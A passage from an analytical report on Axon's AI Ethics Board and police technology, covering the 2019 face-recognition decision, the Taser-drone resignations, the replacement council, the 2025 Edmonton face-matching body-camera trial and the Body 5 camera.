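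The coalition also argued that real-time face recognition would discourage people from speaking and gathering freely, especially at protests. Better accuracy doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a camera that never makes a mistake can identify every protester in its database. The Axon AI Ethics Board shared much of this worry. It wrote that even accurate and fair face recognition would make it far easier for governments to watch people, but neither of its minimum conditions addresses that.

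The case for "not yet" rather than a permanent ban starts with the fact that officers relying on memory also misidentify people. The board thought face recognition had great potential to do better. Cuellar and colleagues similarly conclude that, even with poor images, face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. A permanent ban would also prevent police from using it to find a missing parent with dementia, and it would conflict with the board's view that communities should decide for themselves.

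There was also a practical argument for making the demand conditional. Smith had told NPR in 2018 that it was "counterproductive" to call a technology unethical and say nobody should ever develop it, so he might well have rejected a categorical demand. Every board member, including police chiefs and privacy advocates, supported the conditional one.

The coalition has the better argument about continuous scanning of crowds, which harms free assembly even when the system makes no errors. The board's position makes more sense for a single check of one driver, which the letter may not have covered, since it was about live video. But the board put reliability first, which gave the most prominence to the objection that engineers were most likely to overcome, and a company with a better algorithm can now say that the main reason for waiting is gone.

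### What Axon promised on 27 June 2019

The board asked Axon not to develop any face matching products, whether for body cameras or for Axon Evidence. AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports Smith's reply that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

This commitment was much narrower. Axon could still develop face matching as long as it didn't sell it on cameras. It could also add matching to Axon Evidence, where police could search months of stored video for one person without any change to the cameras. The phrase "at this time" set no date or condition for ending the pause.

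Smith added that face matching deserved more research, and that Axon's AI team would continue to evaluate it and keep the board informed. The board had asked Axon to work with independent researchers on reducing bias, so it had little basis for objecting to research in general. But outsiders can't easily distinguish research on fairness from early work on a product.

The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* said that Axon had agreed to the board's request not to develop face matching products, which went further than Smith's public statement. Mike Wagers, Axon's liaison to the board, gave NPR a different account, saying that Axon would not commercialise the technology on body cameras until the board had had a chance to deliberate on the ethical framework. The board's next meeting was due that September, and its deliberation could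 satisfy that condition even if the technology had not improved.

EFF, which had signed the coalition's letter, welcomed the decision as further support for pausing face surveillance. It also noted that Axon had kept the option of adding face recognition later, and concluded that only laws could settle the matter. It urged Californians to support A.B. 1215, a state bill to ban biometric technology on police body cameras. Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, likewise told NPR that nobody could expect Axon to keep its pledge or other vendors to follow it.

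The technology blog Techdirt was more suspicious of Axon's motives. Its article *Axon Ethics Board Pulls Plug On Facial Recognition Tech* suggested that Axon might be waiting for the political controversy to die down, since San Francisco had just banned police use of face recognition and Congress was holding hearings on it. But the article also said the announcement could do some good whatever the motive, because rivals that sold face recognition would now look unethical next to the market leader, and so would police agencies that insisted on having it.

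## What Axon did with the framework, and how outsiders judged it, 2020 to 2026

After the first report, Axon promised to publish an ethical framework for its product development by the end of 2019, according to the business news site TriplePundit. By the end of 2020, the board's own framework was part of Axon's product development, at least officially. In its summary of the board's 2020 year-end report, the Policing Project listed this among the steps Axon had taken to treat communities as its customers. It didn't specify who at Axon answered the framework's questions, which products they covered or whether a bad answer could stop a product.

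Police Magazine carried a more specific claim from Axon that it had used the framework on the products of a development campaign called Sprint for Justice. One of these products helps supervisors pick out body camera footage to audit. Another, Social Media and Webpage Evidence, let members of the public capture posts and web pages and send them to the police through Axon Citizen. The board reviewed this feature in 2020 and had serious concerns about the privacy of social media content, deepfakes (convincing fake videos), over-policing, and the safety of people who sent in evidence of police misconduct. Axon then disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen.

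The framework's questions on misuse, privacy and criminalisation should have raised these concerns inside Axon. Perhaps they did, and staff brought the feature to the board for that reason. But the Policing Project credits the change to the board's objections, so the case is better evidence for the value of outside review than for that of an in-house checklist.

The board also influenced Fleet 3, an in-car camera that was Axon's first product with a plate reader. After a series of meetings, Axon agreed to nearly all of the board's recommendations for Fleet 3. When the cameras began shipping, Axon advertised that they included safeguards from the board's report on plate readers.

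### The drones and the resignations

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. The members who later resigned described the board's review in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report they wrote with two Policing Project lawyers.

The board spent more than a year on the proposal. Several members thought some uses, such as crowd control at protests, didn't deserve further consideration. The board chose to evaluate the use it found most persuasive, in which officers face an armed person whom they can't safely approach. A Taser 7 reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that position often turn to their guns. The board designed a pilot programme with every safeguard it thought appropriate, then voted eight to four against running it, even assuming Axon would adopt them all.

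Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones. It presented them as an answer to mass shootings, days after a gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones could be kept behind covers in school ceilings until a remote operator launched them. The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated this use. Axon told board members of its plans shortly before the announcement, and Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith to consult the board first.

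Nine of the twelve members resigned within a week, and the board soon disbanded. (The Daily Herald gives the number as eight, but nine former members signed the 2023 report.) Axon paused the project. In their resignation statement, the members said they had "seen Axon reject our advice on some prior occasions", but they didn't name the occasions. Because of the non-disclosure agreements, outsiders may have heard mostly about the advice Axon took.

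The former members never refer to the 2019 framework by name, but they answer most of its questions:

| Question in the 2019 framework | What the former members wrote about the drones |
|---|---|
| What is the problem, and how large is it? | US police shoot and kill over 1,000 people a year. Recent yearly figures were eleven police killings in Germany and three in England and Wales, so the benefit abroad is unclear. |
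| How certain is the benefit? | The few studies of whether Tasers reduce police use of force have mixed results. |
| Could anyone misuse it? | Officers have used ordinary Tasers on young children and people in handcuffs. |
| Would it lead to more enforcement? | Officers might use force more often, even if they used guns less. |
| Could it worsen racial bias? | Police might use the drones disproportionately in Black and brown communities. |
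| Does it put legal rights at risk? | Rules on reasonable force take account of the danger to an officer at the scene, which a remote operator may not face. |
| What precedent would it set? | Competitors might sell versions without safeguards, and abusive governments might copy the design. |

They cover privacy in their objections to cameras in schools, and transparency in a proposed safeguard, a public website with information and video from each use. The main difference is that the board designed the safeguards first instead of last, so that members were judging a definite proposal in its best form.

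The evidence on benefits was thin. Axon agreed to fund a review of Taser research, which found only three studies that could show cause and effect. In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often overall after they got Tasers, and didn't use their guns less. Use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. In Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers over more serious force, but this was in a training exercise with no real danger. In the UK, officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, though the researchers hadn't randomly chosen who carried them. The review is dated December 2022, about seven months after the vote, so members probably voted without the finished version.

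All twelve members still thought the potential benefit was serious. The four who voted for the pilot believed the safeguards reduced the harms enough to try the drones in a few cities, given how many people the police kill. It mattered a great deal to some of them that elected lawmakers would have to authorise any use.

The majority objected that many of the safeguards depended on police agencies following their own policies, which too often go unenforced. The pilot assumed an ideal agency, but the US has about 18,000 agencies of very uneven quality, and a successful pilot would lead to wider sales. Vetting agencies wouldn't fully solve this, because agencies hire officers whom other agencies have fired. One study found just under 1,100 such officers working in Florida in an average year.

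This argument goes further than the framework, which has no provision for rejecting a technology because its harms are intolerable, whatever its benefits. Eight members accepted that the benefit could be large and still voted no. Some also asked whether spending on new weapons would leave less money for alternatives, such as sending someone other than the police to a person in a mental health crisis.

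The board had also moved closer to the views of the coalition behind the 2018 open letter by adding safeguards like those the coalition had proposed, such as vetting customers before a sale and disabling the drones of any agency that misused them.

### The council and framework that replaced them

In September 2022 Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the US and UK, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. They review a limited number of early-stage products each year. This is an improvement in some respects, since the board had asked for early consultation and the coalition had asked for a bigger role for affected communities.

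The council's independence is more doubtful. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The old board's chair, Friedman, was an outsider. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website. Axon has since published a report on the council's 2023 work.

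One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. He had not committed to following the old board's advice either, but that board published detailed reports under its own name, so the public could see some of its advice.

Axon also has a new Responsible Innovation Framework, which Axon (2025) dates to 2024 and describes as a "practical, repeatable approach" to building products. Axon now says the framework guides the development of every product, which is more than the board ever reviewed. The council sees only a few of those products, so Axon's staff presumably apply the framework to the rest on their own.

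The new framework also has a different starting point. Axon's *Responsible innovation* gives guiding principles for each kind of technology. The principle for AI cites its "immense promise" and commits the company to reducing bias and other risks. The one for drones and robots describes them as a "remarkable opportunity" and commits the company to keeping humans in control. An earlier version of the page, Axon's *Innovating Responsibly*, stated that only humans should decide to use force, which was also one of the old board's conditions for the drones.

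These are reasonable commitments, and the attention to bias carries over from 2019. But neither principle includes the 2019 framework's questions about what problem a product would solve, how common the problem is and whether anyone has shown that the product helps. A team could therefore satisfy both principles and still build something with no public benefit.

### Proposals for review from outside the company

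Advisers who can't block a product can do little to make a company listen except publish their objections or resign. Some other technology companies have given outsiders more power. Meta signed a contract to follow its Oversight Board's decisions about content, and it funds that board several years in advance through a trust. The AI company Anthropic set up a trust with special shares that let the trust elect some of the company's directors. The Axon board had no such contract or shares, and Axon paid its members directly.

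Some people who worked with the Axon board came to doubt voluntary review altogether. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was "itself a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, argued that commercial pressure can easily override ethics, and that "law needs to be a backstop". Both objected to the company deciding whether to act on the answers to the framework's questions, rather than to the questions themselves.

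An independent certifier could take over part of that decision. In *Policing Police Tech*, Friedman and colleagues examine the idea of a government or non-profit body that would test whether a police product works and evaluate its effects on privacy, civil rights and racial justice. A product that met the standard would carry a mark, like the Energy Star label on efficient appliances in the US. Friedman and colleagues, all lawyers at the Policing Project, studied the idea for most of a year and consulted more than 50 people from government, industry and civil society.

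Their proposal covers much of the same ground as the 2019 framework but gives the evaluation to someone other than the seller. It could also keep the focus on use cases. For example, a certifier might approve a city's street cameras for ordinary monitoring but not as part of an aerial surveillance system. The example comes from Baltimore, where residents accepted street cameras after public hearings and later learned that the police were also filming the city from planes.

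Friedman and colleagues conclude that certification deserves serious consideration as one part of the solution, but they see major difficulties. Vendors and police agencies would have to be persuaded to take part, and the industry might capture the certifier. A mark of approval could also encourage agencies to buy technology they would otherwise have avoided, or give lawmakers an excuse not to regulate. Axon's conduct supports this caution. A voluntary certificate wouldn't have prevented the drone announcement, since Axon had already shown that it would go ahead after a negative vote, but it would have given police agencies and city councils an independent verdict to consult before buying.

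### Face matching in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, announced that up to 50 officers would test Axon body cameras with face matching. They were "the first police service in the world" to do so, according to their statement in the Municipal Information Network (2025). In 2019 Axon had promised not to sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", and it could argue that a trial is not a sale. But it had also promised to keep the board informed about the technology, and the board no longer existed.

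The police planned to run the trial until the end of December, in daylight only. The software compared faces with two watch lists. One listed 6,341 people the police had flagged under headings such as "violent or assaultive", "escape risk" and "high-risk offender". The other listed 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. Officers received no alerts on the street, and trained reviewers checked possible matches afterwards.

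This arrangement removed the danger that most worried the board, that an armed officer would act on a false alert, but everyone else whose face the cameras scanned still lost some privacy. The lists also differed greatly from the short "most wanted" list that the board had discussed in 2019. About nine in ten of the names were listed because of a police flag or caution, which is the police's own judgement.

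Smith defended the trial as "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, the Daily Herald reported. He said that face matching had become much more accurate since 2019, and that testing it in real conditions would show what safeguards it needed. His argument has some merit, because the board had wanted evidence of benefit before companies developed such products, and that evidence must eventually come from the field.

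However, the trial could produce only some of that evidence. The stated purpose was to make officers safer by warning them about dangerous people nearby, but no officer received a warning, so the trial couldn't show whether warnings make anyone safer. It could show how often the software found people on the lists and how often it was wrong. It was short even for that, and a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week. Biometric Update reported that the police asked for three more weeks, but it is unclear whether they got them.

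On equal accuracy, Axon conceded that distance, lighting and angle can affect all such systems, and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. It said that a human must review every match and that the trial would help it learn what training those reviewers need. Friedman replied that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that he would want more evidence of improvement since 2019. A daylight trial also can't show how the cameras would perform at night, when poor lighting is most likely to matter.

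Friedman's main objection was about public process. He called a pilot "a great idea" in principle, but said this one lacked transparency and accountability, and that neither the police nor a vendor should make such a decision alone. He said, "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead."

The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the city's police, reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections, because it was only a test to collect data. The public announcement came more than two months later, and the cameras were in use the next day. This falls well short of the open process that the board had wanted before any jurisdiction adopted the technology, though the police could answer that a test is not adoption.

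Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the required assessment of privacy risks on the day of the announcement. She said the police needed her approval before starting, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police said they had to submit the assessment but didn't need her permission for a trial.

The dispute was still going on in April 2026, when CBC News obtained documents about the trial. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that the documents raised privacy concerns, including about wording that could allow the police to share sensitive data, and that McLeod was still reviewing the project. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, but the commission's chair, Ben Henderson, disagreed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition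 Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Henderson said he expected the police to issue a report on the trial before taking further action.

### The Body 5 camera

On 24 October 2026 Axon announced its next body camera, the Body 5. Axon (2026) did not mention face recognition in the announcement. It said the camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life than the previous generation, so the battery limits that the board noted in 2019 are easing.

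The Pro model has an extra lens for scanning driver's licences, which lets an officer check for warrants in seconds without going back to the car. Officers can check most drivers this way, and the first use of face matching the board imagined would have let them do the same for drivers without a licence to hand. Because so many warrants are for minor offences, faster checks could mean more arrests over unpaid fines.

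Axon says that its Responsible Innovation Framework and its council guide the camera's development, and that the Pro will gain new AI features as they become available. When a city buys the camera, it therefore can't yet evaluate everything the camera will do. To follow the 2019 approach, the city would have to review each new use when Axon offers it.
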